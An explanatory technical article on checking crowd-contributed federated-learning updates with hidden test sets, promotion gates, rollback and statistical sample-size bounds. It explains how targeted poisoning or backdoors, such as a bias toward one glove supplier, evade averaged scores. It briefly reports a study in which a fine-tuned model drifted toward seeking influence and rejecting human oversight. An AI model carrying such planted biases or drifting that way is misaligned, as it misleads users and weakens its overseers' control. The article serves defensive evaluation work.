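# Hidden-test gates, staged rollout and automatic rollback for crowd-contributed model updates

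## How crowd-contributed updates reach users

Hidden-test gates, staged rollout and automatic rollback are safeguards for machine-learning models that many outside parties help to train. In the best-known setting, federated learning, phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of a shared model on data they keep to themselves and send back only the resulting changes. An operator combines those changes into a new version of the model for everyone. Any contributor may have faulty data, faulty software or bad intentions, so the operator needs ways to check the new version before users depend on it and to undo a release that turns out badly.

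The safeguards work well against a model that has become worse in general, but much less well against one that someone has biased on a single subject and left otherwise unchanged.

### The route from contributor to user

An operator that uses all three safeguards proceeds roughly like this:

1. The operator sends the current model to a set of contributors, and each of them trains it for a while on local data.
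2. The contributors send back their updates. The operator combines these into a single aggregated update and applies it to the current model, which gives a candidate model.
3. The operator scores the candidate on a hidden test set, a collection of evaluation items that contributors cannot see and so cannot train towards.
4. A promotion gate, which is a rule fixed in advance, compares the scores with stated conditions. A typical condition is that the candidate scores no more than one point below the current model. A candidate that fails goes no further.
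5. A small random share of users receives the candidate while everybody else keeps the current model (a canary test).
6. Measurements on those users decide what happens next. Either the operator widens the release in stages, or it returns to the last accepted version. That return is a rollback, and it is automatic if a measured condition triggers it without a human decision.

Real systems arrange the steps differently. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google trains models on Android phones, including the next-word predictor in its Gboard keyboard. In each round, the server picks a few hundred phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered network. It invites 30 per cent more than it needs because 6 to 10 per cent drop out and others are slow. The keyboard model went through 3,000 rounds in five days, on text from 1.5 million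 users, and no user saw its predictions during that time. The decisive check came after training, when the finished model went into live A/B experiments, in which some users get the new model, others keep the old one, and engineers compare the two groups.

Google's phones also computed quality scores on local data held out from training. This was not strictly a hidden test set, because the data was on the contributors' own devices. The program that would run on the phones also had to meet several conditions before the server accepted it. Its code had to be peer-reviewed, its tests had to pass in simulation, its resource use had to be tolerable, and it had to be compatible with older software. These checks came before training, so they could not cover the trained weights.

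### What an update is, and how the operator combines many

A neural network can be treated here as a long list of numbers called parameters or weights. The keyboard model had about 1.4 million of them. Training adjusts these numbers so that the model's outputs fit the data better. An update lists the change in each parameter, which is its value after local training minus its value before. No entry is labelled "arithmetic" or "punctuation", for example, so an operator can learn very little from reading an update about how it will affect the model's behaviour.

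The standard way to combine updates comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who also gave federated learning its name. Their method, federated averaging, takes a weighted average of the locally trained models:

w(new) = (n₁/n) · w₁ + (n₂/n) · w₂ + … + (n_K/n) · w_K

Here w₁ is the model that contributor 1 sends back, n₁ is the number of training examples behind it, K is the number of contributors in the round, and n is the total number of examples. A contributor with more data moves the result further. Suppose one parameter stands at 0.50 and three contributors train it:

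| Contributor | Examples | Value after local training | Change | Share of all examples | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.80 | +0.30 | 0.1 | +0.03 |
| B | 300 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.3 | +0.03 |
| C | 600 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.6 | −0.03 |

The weighted changes add up to +0.03, so the candidate's value for this parameter is 0.53. The operator repeats the sum for every parameter.

Averaging two neural networks does not always produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit-recognition networks, training each network on 600 images. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it did better on the full training set than either of them. Federated averaging meets this condition because every contributor in a round starts from the same current model. The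 experiments assumed cooperative contributors, and McMahan and colleagues mentioned corrupted updates as a practical problem but did not address it.

### Secure aggregation

Raw data stay with the contributor, but an update can still reveal some of them. A language model commonly has, for each word in its vocabulary, at least one parameter that changes only if the user has typed that word, so the non-zero entries of an update can show which words the user has recently typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, gave this example and designed a protocol to prevent such leaks. Their starting point was that the server does not need individual updates, because federated averaging requires only sums.

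In the example above, each contributor multiplies its change by its number of examples, which gives 30 for A, 30 for B and −30 for C. Before sending anything, each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B agree on 17, A and C on 52, and B and C on 8. Then A sends 30 + 17 + 52 = 99, B sends 30 − 17 + 8 = 21, and C sends −30 − 52 − 8 = −90. The server adds 99, 21 and −90 and gets 30, because each secret number is added once and subtracted once. Dividing by the 1,000 examples gives +0.03, as before. In the actual protocol, the numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so that a masked value looks uniformly random to the server.

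When a phone loses its connection, it leaves masks that no longer cancel. The contributors therefore hold pieces of one another's secrets, and enough of them can help the server remove the leftover masks. A second mask on each update prevents the server from uncovering a phone's update by pretending that the phone has dropped out.

All of this protects contributors from a curious server. Protecting the model from contributors is a separate aim, and the 2016 analysis assumed that every user follows the protocol honestly. The total is 30 whether the contributors sent 30, 30 and −30 or 10, 10 and 10, so the operator cannot tell whether everyone agreed or one party opposed the others. The later Google system gave the operator slightly more detail. Because the resources it needed grew with the square of the number of users, it masked updates within groups of up to a few hundred phones and then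 added the group totals without masking them. The operator could therefore see each group's total, though this still combined many people's updates.

In a briefing published by the European Union (2025), staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor and of Spain's data protection agency describe two checks that require the server to see each update separately. The server can look for outliers, meaning updates whose statistics differ sharply from the rest, or it can measure "model utility" by adding one contributor's parameters to the current model and testing whether quality improves. The briefing also lists secure aggregation among its privacy safeguards, but in its plain form secure aggregation rules out both checks. Martinez del Rincon and Alouani point out in *Federated Learning Security* that hiding individual contributions can make malicious ones harder to detect. They add that the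 usual statistical filters rely on hostile updates looking different from normal ones, which may not hold in practice. Some research designs have each contributor attach a cryptographic proof that the hidden update passes a check, which would restore some of the operator's ability to screen updates. Without something similar, the operator can test little beyond the combined model.

### Weights, data and ratings

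Volunteers can also supply training data, such as labelled emails or translated sentences, instead of weight updates, and the operator does the training. This puts the operator in a stronger position, because people and programs can check the items before training, and an operator that has kept records can remove one contributor's items and retrain. The European briefing distinguishes data poisoning (false data in the training process) from model poisoning (tampering with the update itself, on the device or on its way to the server). In federated learning, this distinction is of limited use to the operator, who receives an update in either case and never sees the data behind it.

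User ratings are the simplest form of contribution. A user presses a thumbs-up button, picks one of two answers, or accepts a keyboard suggestion, and the operator trains the model on many such signals. A rater can reward or punish only what the model has already produced, and the operator can limit how much any one account counts. But a single rating reveals almost nothing about the rater's motive, and ratings from a few thousand people who like a product can look much the same as ratings from a few thousand accounts controlled by one person.

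By the end of training, all three have become changed weights in a candidate model. The gate then evaluates the candidate's answers, regardless of what produced them.

### A lost skill and a favoured supplier

A capability regression is a loss of general performance that shows across many kinds of input. Suppose a company's staff use an assistant for all sorts of office questions, and a bad aggregated update weakens its arithmetic. Budgets, dates, discounts and unit conversions all involve calculation, so perhaps 200 of the 1,000 office questions in a hidden test set would require some. If the assistant now gets 60 more of these wrong, its score falls by six points, and only a very lax gate would let the updated model through. If it did reach users, they would notice wrong totals and complain.

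An update could leave all of that intact and still make the assistant recommend one particular supplier whenever somebody asks where to buy laboratory gloves. Two of the 1,000 questions might mention gloves, or none. Even two may not reveal the problem, because the supplier sells gloves and is a defensible answer to each question. The fault is that recommendations that used to vary now all name the same supplier. Users are unlikely to notice either, since each of them sees one sensible-looking reply. This is a narrow targeted bias, a deliberate shift on one subject, group, product or trigger that leaves other behaviour almost unchanged. If the shift appears only when the question contains a feature chosen by the attacker, it is a backdoor, and a tester who does not know the feature is unlikely to include it. Martinez del Rincon and Alouani similarly divide attacks on federated learning into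 those that degrade the whole model and those that insert hidden behaviour.

### Two ways for a gate to err

A promotion gate can accept a bad candidate or reject a good one even when the test measures exactly the right thing, because a finite set of questions gives a noisy score. If the gate allows candidates to score up to one point below the current model, a candidate that is truly as good as that model may score 1.2 points below it by chance and be rejected. Another that is truly two points worse may score only 0.8 points below and pass. A stricter margin lets fewer bad candidates through but rejects more good ones. To reduce both errors at once, the operator needs better evidence, which mostly means more test items.

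The errors also have different consequences. Rejecting a good candidate wastes the contributors' work and leaves users with the older model for a while. Accepting a bad one harms users until a person or an automated system reverses the release, and automatic rollback shortens that period only if one of the measurements it monitors changes.

Changing the margin does not help the gate catch a fault that the test does not score. Suppose two candidates differ only in the glove supplier they favor, and the test set has no question about gloves. They receive the same score, so the gate passes both or neither. A stricter margin would reject more clean candidates and more tilted ones in equal proportion. An error rate quoted for a gate therefore applies to a particular fault, usually a drop in average accuracy, and does not measure how often the gate misses a tilt toward one supplier.

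### What official guidance recommends

On 20 July 2026, Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission and Infocomm Media Development Authority released a guide to running federated learning, as MLex (2026) reported. GovTech, the government's technology agency, wrote a technical companion, the *Federated Learning Deployment Guide*. Its first version also dates from July 2026, according to GovTech's *Credits and Version History* (2026). The companion is meant for federations of organisations, such as hospitals, and not for crowds of phones.

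GovTech's chapter *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management* warns, "Aggregate global performance can hide poor performance for specific participants or groups." GovTech therefore recommends reporting scores for each participant and, where permitted and appropriate, for subgroups, alongside the overall figure. It also recommends testing for leaks of private data and running a robustness or poisoning test, which checks whether abnormal client updates can distort the model's behaviour. A registry should record each model's release gates and the version to roll back to.

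GovTech's *Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations* requires a model to pass agreed criteria for performance, fairness, robustness and privacy before production use. Someone must be responsible for rollback, and the operator must have tested the procedure or set a date for testing it. After release, GovTech wants operators to watch for falling performance and data drift, compare a retrained model with its predecessor, and keep backups of approved versions.

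An operator that followed this advice would detect the lost arithmetic several times. It would also learn if the model served one hospital worse than the rest. Secure aggregation would not prevent this, because each site can score the finished model on its own data. The glove-supplier bias is harder to detect because it affects every site and every group of people alike. It depends on the subject of the question, and GovTech does not list subject among its breakdowns. Only the poisoning test addresses this bias directly. GovTech describes that test in a single line of the evaluation chapter and leaves the operator to choose which behaviours to look for.

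A federation of organisations also knows who its members are. GovTech's *Privacy and Security Controls* calls for a certificate for each client, which the operator can revoke, and for audit logs tied to that identity. Google wanted its phones to take part anonymously, so it relied on an Android mechanism that helps confirm that a device and its software are genuine. Bonawitz and colleagues did not address the use of genuine phones in bulk to steer a model. They expected live A/B experiments to reveal a model made worse by uneven participation or other problems. That is reasonable for a keyboard whose suggestions get worse, but an experiment would reveal a steered model only if the steering changed one of the metrics being tracked.

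## The 2008 spam-filter experiment and why averages hide narrow changes

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a contribution only if adding it makes the model no worse on held-out data. They used SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, or ham. It uses these counts to score each new message and label it spam, ham or unsure.

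In the setting of the 2008 experiment, an organisation retrains its spam filter every week or so on all the mail its users receive. Anyone who can email the organisation can therefore add to the training data, including people who want the filter to fail.

Nelson and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. The broad kind makes the filter misclassify so much legitimate mail that users switch it off. One version caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail when attack messages made up only 1 per cent of the training set. The targeted kind blocks one message. Their example is a company that wants to stop rival bids for a contract from reaching the customer, a motive much like the glove supplier's. When the attacker knew 30 per cent of the words in the target message, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60 per cent of targets.

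### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues' defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures each email's effect on the filter before the email enters the training set. To test an email, they drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing mail. They trained the filter once on the 20 messages and once on the same 20 plus the email under test, then compared the errors the two versions made on the 50. They did this for five random draws and averaged the results. If an email did significant damage on average, they left it out.

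The experiment tested the procedure on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the broad attack, with 15 repetitions of each variant. Half of the mail was spam, so a validation set held about 25 ham messages. Adding a broad attack email always reduced the number of correctly labelled ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while the most damaging ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. A threshold between these figures catches every broad attack email and flags none of the ordinary spam.

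RONI could not tell targeted attack emails from ordinary spam. Nelson and colleagues explained that a broad attack affects all kinds of mail, including the messages used for the check, whereas a targeted attack is aimed at a single future message. Its damage may not show up in a test on mail the organisation already has.

The researchers described this as an "initial small experiment" and planned larger ones. With only 20 training messages, the email under test makes up almost 5 per cent of the enlarged set, which probably explains how adding a harmless spam email could reduce the number of correctly classified ham messages by as much as 4.4. The threshold was based on the gap between 4.4 and 6.8 in the same emails it then separated, so the perfect result is weak evidence about new mail. The ordinary emails tested were all spam, so the experiment doesn't show how often RONI would reject legitimate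 mail.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, ran a larger test, with 100 training and 100 validation messages in each comparison. To set the threshold, they first ran 50 ordinary emails through the procedure and measured how much their effects on accuracy varied. They then rejected any email whose effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median of those 50.

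RONI again caught every broad attack email, but this time it also rejected 2.8 per cent of ordinary ham and 3.1 per cent of ordinary spam. It removed only 7 per cent of targeted attack emails when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25 per cent when the attacker knew all of them. Even in that last case, the filter labelled 79 per cent of the target messages as spam or unsure.

RONI's catch rate probably rises from 7 to 25 per cent because attack emails that contain more of the target's words also share more words with other mail, so they disturb more of the validation messages. Barreno and colleagues describe a spectrum from targeted attacks, which focus on one input, to indiscriminate attacks, which cover a wide class. RONI catches more attacks towards the indiscriminate end, where the damage is more widespread.

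The researchers' unoptimised version of the procedure made training take about a hundred times longer. They also warned that it might reject the first examples of a new type of spam, which can look very different from earlier spam and more like some of the legitimate mail in the training set. Any system of this kind, including later ones that apply a with-and-without test to combined updates, could similarly reject an honest contributor whose data is unusual.

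### How an average dilutes a narrow change

The spam result follows from simple arithmetic, which applies to any test that ends in an average. Suppose an update affects a share p of the test items and leaves the others alone. Before the update, the affected items have an average score of a and the others an average of b. The update changes the affected items' average by d. Then:

overall score before = p · a + (1 − p) · b

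overall score after = p · (a + d) + (1 − p) · b

change in overall score = p · d

For the assistant that lost some of its arithmetic, p is 0.2 (200 of 1,000 questions) and d is −30 percentage points (60 of those 200), so the overall score falls by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points.

Suppose that one question in a thousand is about laboratory gloves (p = 0.001). A hidden test set of 2,000 items would then contain about two glove questions. Even if an update turned every glove answer from right to wrong (d = −100 points), the overall score would fall by only 0.1 points, and a gate that allows a one-point drop would pass the candidate. With that margin, getting every question on a subject wrong can fail a candidate by itself only if the subject makes up more than 1 per cent of the test.

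Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would not help, because chance alone moves the score by more than that. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For items marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of items)

Here the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. The glove questions could shift the average by at most about a ninth of that.

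The operator can reduce the noise by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers item by item. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so the comparison cancels much of the variation. Miller and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend this paired comparison where practical, because it makes the test more sensitive without requiring more questions. If the candidate and the current model differed only on gloves, two changed answers would be easy to spot.

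Usually, though, many other answers change as well. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them, which need less memory or computation because, for example, they use less precise numbers. In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the median comparison, only one of the two models was right on 12 per cent of items. If a candidate differed that much from the current model, the paired standard error on 2,000 items would be √(0.12 / 2,000), or nearly 0.8 percentage points. A single round of updates may well change fewer answers than compression does, but the change in the two glove answers would still have to be distinguishable from any other changes.

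Checking the changed answers by hand is also harder than it sounds. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared successive OpenAI models by asking each of them every question 50 times. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on a 300-prompt instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points. But the newer model was reliably worse on 8.3 per cent of the prompts, meaning that its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. A reviewer would therefore have 25 prompts to investigate after an ordinary upgrade, with no suggestion that anyone had tampered with the model.

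*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the same dilution in a test for changes in a model's behaviour. Kaplan trained a model further on subtly harmful medical advice and, in a preliminary run, questioned it on seven aspects of its conduct. The overall score did not move, although two aspects clearly shifted: whether the model sought more resources or influence for itself, and whether it accepted human oversight. The average hid these shifts even though two aspects out of seven is a far larger share than one question in a thousand.

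### Too few affected items

A gate can miss the supplier bias for two separate reasons, and extra test items help with only one of them.

The test may contain too few questions about gloves, or none. If each item is a random draw, the chance that a set of n items contains no glove question is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. If one question in a thousand is about gloves, an operator needs about 3,000 random items to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same formula in reverse, so that after that many trials without an event, an observer can treat its rate as below p. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026)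 cites versions of this kind of bound from 1934 and 1983.

In the 2008 false-alarm test, none of the 120 ordinary spam messages was flagged. By the reversed formula, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3/120, or 2.5 per cent. The later figure for spam, 3.1 per cent at a different threshold, is not far above that.

Including a glove question in the test is not enough, because the average still hides a change in the glove answers. The table assumes that accuracy is 80 per cent, one question in a thousand is about gloves, and the update turns every glove answer from right to wrong.

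| Random test items | Expected glove questions | Chance of at least one | Fall in overall score (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 86% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 100,000 | 100 | almost 100% | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 640,000 | 640 | almost 100% | 0.1 | 0.05 |

More data reduces the noise around the expected fall without making the fall larger. The fall reaches twice the standard error only at about 640,000 items. Pairing would lower that number, but writing 100 glove questions and scoring them separately would take far less work. Within that slice p is 1, so the expected fall is the full d. The main difficulty with tests per topic is that somebody has to think of the topic first, in this case gloves.

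Users will ask about gloves whether or not the test covers them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a model in use often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its testers tried. If one question in a thousand is about gloves, an assistant that answers ten million questions a day would give glove advice 10,000 times a day after being tested on two glove questions.

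RONI's failure on targeted emails was of this kind. Its score was suitable, because it would have counted a blocked bid as an error had the bid been among the validation messages. But the bid did not exist yet, and adding more of the organisation's old mail to the validation set would have helped only if some of it resembled the bid.

### A score that does not register the bias

The other possibility is that d is zero, as when the test accepts any supplier that sells suitable gloves. If the current model spreads its recommendations evenly over four such suppliers and the candidate always names the same one, both get full marks on every glove question. The overall score then changes by p · 0 = 0, however common glove questions are, so adding more of them to the test would not reveal the change in recommendations.

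The operator needs a different measurement, such as how often each supplier appears. Twenty glove questions would be plenty to show the favoured supplier's share rising from 25 to 100 per cent.

Kaplan describes both gaps in tests that use a second AI model as the judge. If the judge makes the same mistakes on the old and new versions, those mistakes cancel in the comparison, so even an imperfect judge can detect a change. The judge cannot detect a change that lies entirely within its blind spots (d = 0) or in behaviour that no question tests (p = 0).

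The conditions of a test can also bring d close to zero. One of Kaplan's models, which can reason step by step before it answers, had received further training on medical advice, three-quarters of which was harmful. With reasoning on, it gave acceptable answers to questions about self-interest only 1.2 points less often than a version trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. Asking more questions with reasoning on would have measured the 1.2-point gap more precisely but would not have revealed the 30-point gap.

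*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) criticises methods that look for corrupt data by its effect on test-set performance, because deliberately poisoned data may have no such effect. In the supplier example, the poisoned data may not affect accuracy, but it does affect the supplier count.

The supplier bias combines both problems, so fixing one is not enough. If the operator adds thousands of glove questions but still marks any real glove seller correct, d stays at zero. If the operator instead counts the suppliers named in the original 2,000-item test, there are only two glove answers to count, and an unbiased model would name the same supplier in both a quarter of the time by chance. The operator needs enough glove questions and a score that registers favouritism, and has to suspect a bias towards a glove supplier before preparing either. An extension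 of RONI called tRONI, which checks how training affects an attacker's targets, has the same limitation. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) notes that tRONI assumes the defender already knows those targets.

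## How large a hidden test set must be and how reuse weakens it

A hidden test set loses some of its value each time contributors learn a result from it. Operators score many candidates on the same items because a crowd may produce a new candidate every day and labelling new items takes people's time. The results can influence contributors' next updates, even if they don't intend it. After enough rounds, a rising score may mean only that the model has come to suit those items.

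### How repeated scores give the test away

Machine-learning competitions ran into this problem early. On Kaggle, a site that hosts them, participants submit predictions for items whose correct labels the organiser withholds, and a public leaderboard shows the scores. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a team changes its model in response to a score, the model depends on the hidden data. The team's score can then keep rising without any improvement in the model's true performance.

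Chance alone can make scores on a reused test set too high. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and the operator scores each on 2,000 items. The standard error is 0.9 points. If the candidates' chance errors are independent, the best score will be about 82 per cent. A contributor who builds on that candidate has selected it for its luck on these 2,000 items, and further rounds of selection inflate the score more.

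Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, simulated a participant who had no model and worked only from the returned scores. The leaderboard used 4,000 items and, like Kaggle's, reported scores to five decimal places. The participant's leaderboard score rose well above chance, but their final submission did no better than chance on 8,000 other items.

Their remedy, the Ladder mechanism, publishes a score only if it clearly beats the previous best:

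1. The operator fixes a step size, say one point, and keeps a record of the best published score, say 80.
2. When a submission arrives, the operator computes its score privately.
3. If the score beats the record by more than one point, the operator publishes it, rounded to the nearest point, as the new record.
4. Otherwise the operator publishes the old record again.

A submission that scores 80.6 therefore gets the reply 80, and so does one that scores 74. The participant cannot tell the two apart, so they cannot build on small gains that came from chance. With one-point steps, the record can rise at most about 100 times however many submissions arrive, so nearly all replies repeat the previous one.

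Blum and Hardt proved that, under the Ladder, the error in the published record grows at most with the cube root of log(k)/n, for k submissions and n test items. Under the usual method, it can grow with the square root of k/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore multiplies the Ladder's error bound by about 1.26, while the usual method's error can grow tenfold. However, halving the Ladder's bound takes roughly eight times as many test items, whereas halving the error of a one-off average takes only four times as many.

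They also reran a real Kaggle contest, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. The ranking barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does not distort a ranking that is already reliable. The evidence that it helps comes from the proof and the simulation. Zheng (2015) later found in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* that a participant could defeat the self-adjusting version.

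A promotion gate that accepts a candidate only when it clearly beats the current model works much like the Ladder. Blum and Hardt suggest that many analysts use a hidden set in a similar way, checking only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best, and that this may explain why reuse sometimes does little harm in practice.

### A gate written as a condition

In software engineering, continuous integration means running a fixed set of tests automatically whenever a programmer submits a change. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built such a system for machine-learning models. The operator writes the gate as a condition on three quantities: the new model's accuracy (n), the old model's accuracy (o), and the share of predictions on which the two models differ (d). For example:

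n − o > 0.02 ± 0.01 and d < 0.10 ± 0.01

This requires a gain of two points and changes to less than a tenth of the predictions. The figures after the ± sign are error tolerances, or how far each measurement may be from the true value. The operator also sets the test's reliability, which is the probability that it gives a valid answer (such as 0.9999), and the number of candidates the test set must serve (such as 32). The system uses these settings to calculate how many test items the operator must supply, then tests each new model and passes or fails it.

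Even allowing for a one-point error, the example's first requirement is met if the measured gain is above three points and not met if it is below one point. A gain between one and three points is inconclusive, so the operator decides in advance how to count it. In the mode free of false positives, it counts as a fail, so a candidate that does not meet the condition almost never passes. In the mode free of false negatives, it counts as a pass, so the gate almost never rejects a candidate that does meet the condition. Renggli and colleagues' users preferred the first mode when they required an improvement and the second when they only wanted to catch gross faults.

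The system also counts how often it has used the test set. When the count reaches the agreed number, the system alerts the operator that a new set is needed, and the developers can use the old one for their own experiments.

### Where 46,000 labels come from

The basic sample sizes come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. For n independent test items, each marked right or wrong, it gives:

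chance that the measured accuracy is too high by more than ε ≤ exp(−2 · ε² · n)

(From here on, n is the number of items and ε the error tolerance.) The operator wants this chance to be no more than δ, which is 0.0001 for a reliability of 0.9999. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2 · ε²)

With a tolerance of one point (ε = 0.01), n is 9.21 / 0.0002, or about 46,000 labels for a single model.

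To test 32 models with the same reliability, the operator must keep the chance of an error on any of them within δ. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so limiting each to δ/32 is enough. The formula then gives ln(32/δ) / 0.0002, or about 63,000 labels. This works only if the operator withholds the results, because the inequality assumes that nobody chose a model based on the test items.

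If developers learn each verdict, the next model may depend on all the verdicts before it. After one verdict there are two possible histories, pass or fail, and after H verdicts there are 2^H. A developer who follows a fixed strategy would submit a particular model after each history. Nobody knows beforehand which history will occur, so the guarantee must cover all of them, and the operator divides δ by 2^H:

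n = (H · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2 · ε²)

For H = 32 there are over four billion histories, but the requirement rises only to about 157,000 labels because the formula takes the logarithm of the number of histories. Each disclosed verdict adds about 3,500 labels to the requirement. If the results are withheld, the same 3,500 extra labels are enough to double the number of models from 32 to 64.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious label count because it allows for any true accuracy. For one model known to be about 80 per cent accurate, the usual standard-error calculation gives roughly 22,000 labels. Renggli and colleagues thought 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, since two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds each. That pace is plausible for sorting short messages by emotion, one of their examples, but judging an assistant's answer to an office question takes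 far longer.

The guaranteed tolerance is much wider for a small part of the test set than for the whole. If one question in a thousand is about laboratory gloves, a random set of 46,000 contains about 46 of them. The same formula gives a tolerance of 32 points for accuracy on those 46 alone. The operator would need about 3,200 questions per subject, or 3.2 million in all, to reduce the tolerance to five points on each of 1,000 subjects at once.

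### Savings from comparing the same answers

Testing a condition on the difference in accuracy between two models requires more labels if the operator estimates each accuracy separately, because both estimates contain errors. With a one-point tolerance on the difference, testing 32 models requires about 267,000 labels if the operator withholds the results and 642,000 if the operator discloses each verdict.

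The paired comparison from the previous section removes the need for most of these labels. On each item, the new model scores one point more than the old one, one point less, or the same. If their scores differ on at most a tenth of the items, the average difference varies much less. Bennett's inequality, unlike Hoeffding's, accounts for this lower variance. It reduces the requirement to about 29,000 labels if results are withheld and 67,000 if verdicts are disclosed.

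The operator needs to label only the items on which the two models differ, because when both give the same prediction, they score the same whatever the right answer is. For a single new model that changes a tenth of the predictions, the operator can run both models on about 22,000 unlabelled items and label the 2,188 on which they differ. At five seconds per item, labelling takes about three hours.

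Renggli and colleagues tried the system on eight successive models from a competition to classify emotions in messages. The test set had 5,509 items, but Hoeffding's inequality alone would have required 44,268 for a two-point tolerance and a reliability of 0.998. Because successive models differed on at most a tenth of their predictions, the 5,509 items were enough when results were withheld. When each verdict was disclosed, the same items supported a tolerance of 2.2 points. All three versions of the gate they tried selected the seventh model, which also had the best test accuracy.

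These savings suit classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. Two versions of an assistant rarely word an answer identically, so somebody must decide which differences count before the operator can measure the share of changed predictions. Limiting that share also does not stop the supplier bias. If an update changes only the answers about gloves, and one question in a thousand is about gloves, the change is far below a limit of one in ten.

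### Verdicts in a crowd

In ease.ml/ci, one development team receives one series of verdicts. If the gate for a crowd-trained model tests only the combined candidate, a thousand contributors all see the same result, and 32 candidates disclose 32 verdicts. If the operator instead tests every contributor's update and tells each contributor the result, 32 rounds disclose 32,000 verdicts. Contributors can share their results, and one party may control many accounts, so in the worst case every verdict influences later updates. For that case, putting 32,000 in place of 32 in the formula gives about 111 million labels, far more than any operator could collect.

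Zheng proved a similar result for the Ladder. The number of test items that guarantees a given precision rises in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. With one account, guaranteeing one-point precision takes about a million items, ignoring constants and logarithms. A participant who opens a new account for every submission gains as much from the Ladder as from an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt offered a stricter variant that does not rely on one account per participant, because it keeps a record for each place on the leaderboard instead of each team. A gate for a shared model can likewise use a single record.

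Secure aggregation keeps the number of disclosed test results small, because the operator cannot see individual updates and so cannot report a result for each one.

The operator can also delay verdicts, limit submissions or replace the test items. Here are the costs of these options for a one-point tolerance on accuracy and a reliability of 0.9999:

| Arrangement | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 32 candidates, verdicts withheld until the set is retired | 63,000 |
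| 32 candidates, each verdict disclosed | 157,000 |
| 8 candidates, each verdict disclosed | 74,000 |
| Up to 32 candidates, new set after the first pass | 63,000 per set |
| 32 candidates, new set for each | 2.0 million |

Delaying the release of test results takes the fewest resources, but it is difficult when training continues from the accepted model, because contributors receive that model at the start of the next round and can see whether it has changed. The operator could keep them on a separate training version and test only at the end, as Google did with its keyboard model, which it tested live after 3,000 rounds.

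Limiting submissions means putting more rounds of training into each candidate. Users wait longer for improvements, and when a candidate fails, the operator must search more updates for the cause. A limit per account does not help if contributors can open more accounts for free.

Replacing the test set after each pass needs no more items per set than withholding the results. While a set is in use, every earlier verdict on it was a fail, so only one history is possible at each step. This takes few new labels when passes are rare, but a gate that passes most candidates would need another 63,000 labels nearly every time. The operator should also run the current model on the new items, because otherwise a change in the score might only mean that the new questions are easier or harder.

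Replacement also keeps the test in line with what users now ask. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier procedures for limiting approval errors over time rely on the data distribution staying the same.

Better statistical corrections can reduce how much reuse weakens a test set. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) proposes procedures for medical software, where test data are scarce. The 2^H calculation divides the permitted chance of error equally among all possible histories, including very unlikely ones. The paper's procedures give more of it to the histories the developer expects, and when a modification passes, they transfer its share to later tests. They also account for the similarity between successive models, which tend to make the same mistakes.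 In the paper's experiments, these procedures kept wrong approvals within the set limit and approved substantially more good modifications than the standard correction.

In one of these procedures, the developer describes in advance how updates would proceed, and the procedure works best when the real updates resemble that plan. Feng and colleagues justify this by noting that analysts do not usually try to overfit the test set. Such a plan is possible for a company retraining its own model, but not for an operator who receives updates from a thousand strangers.

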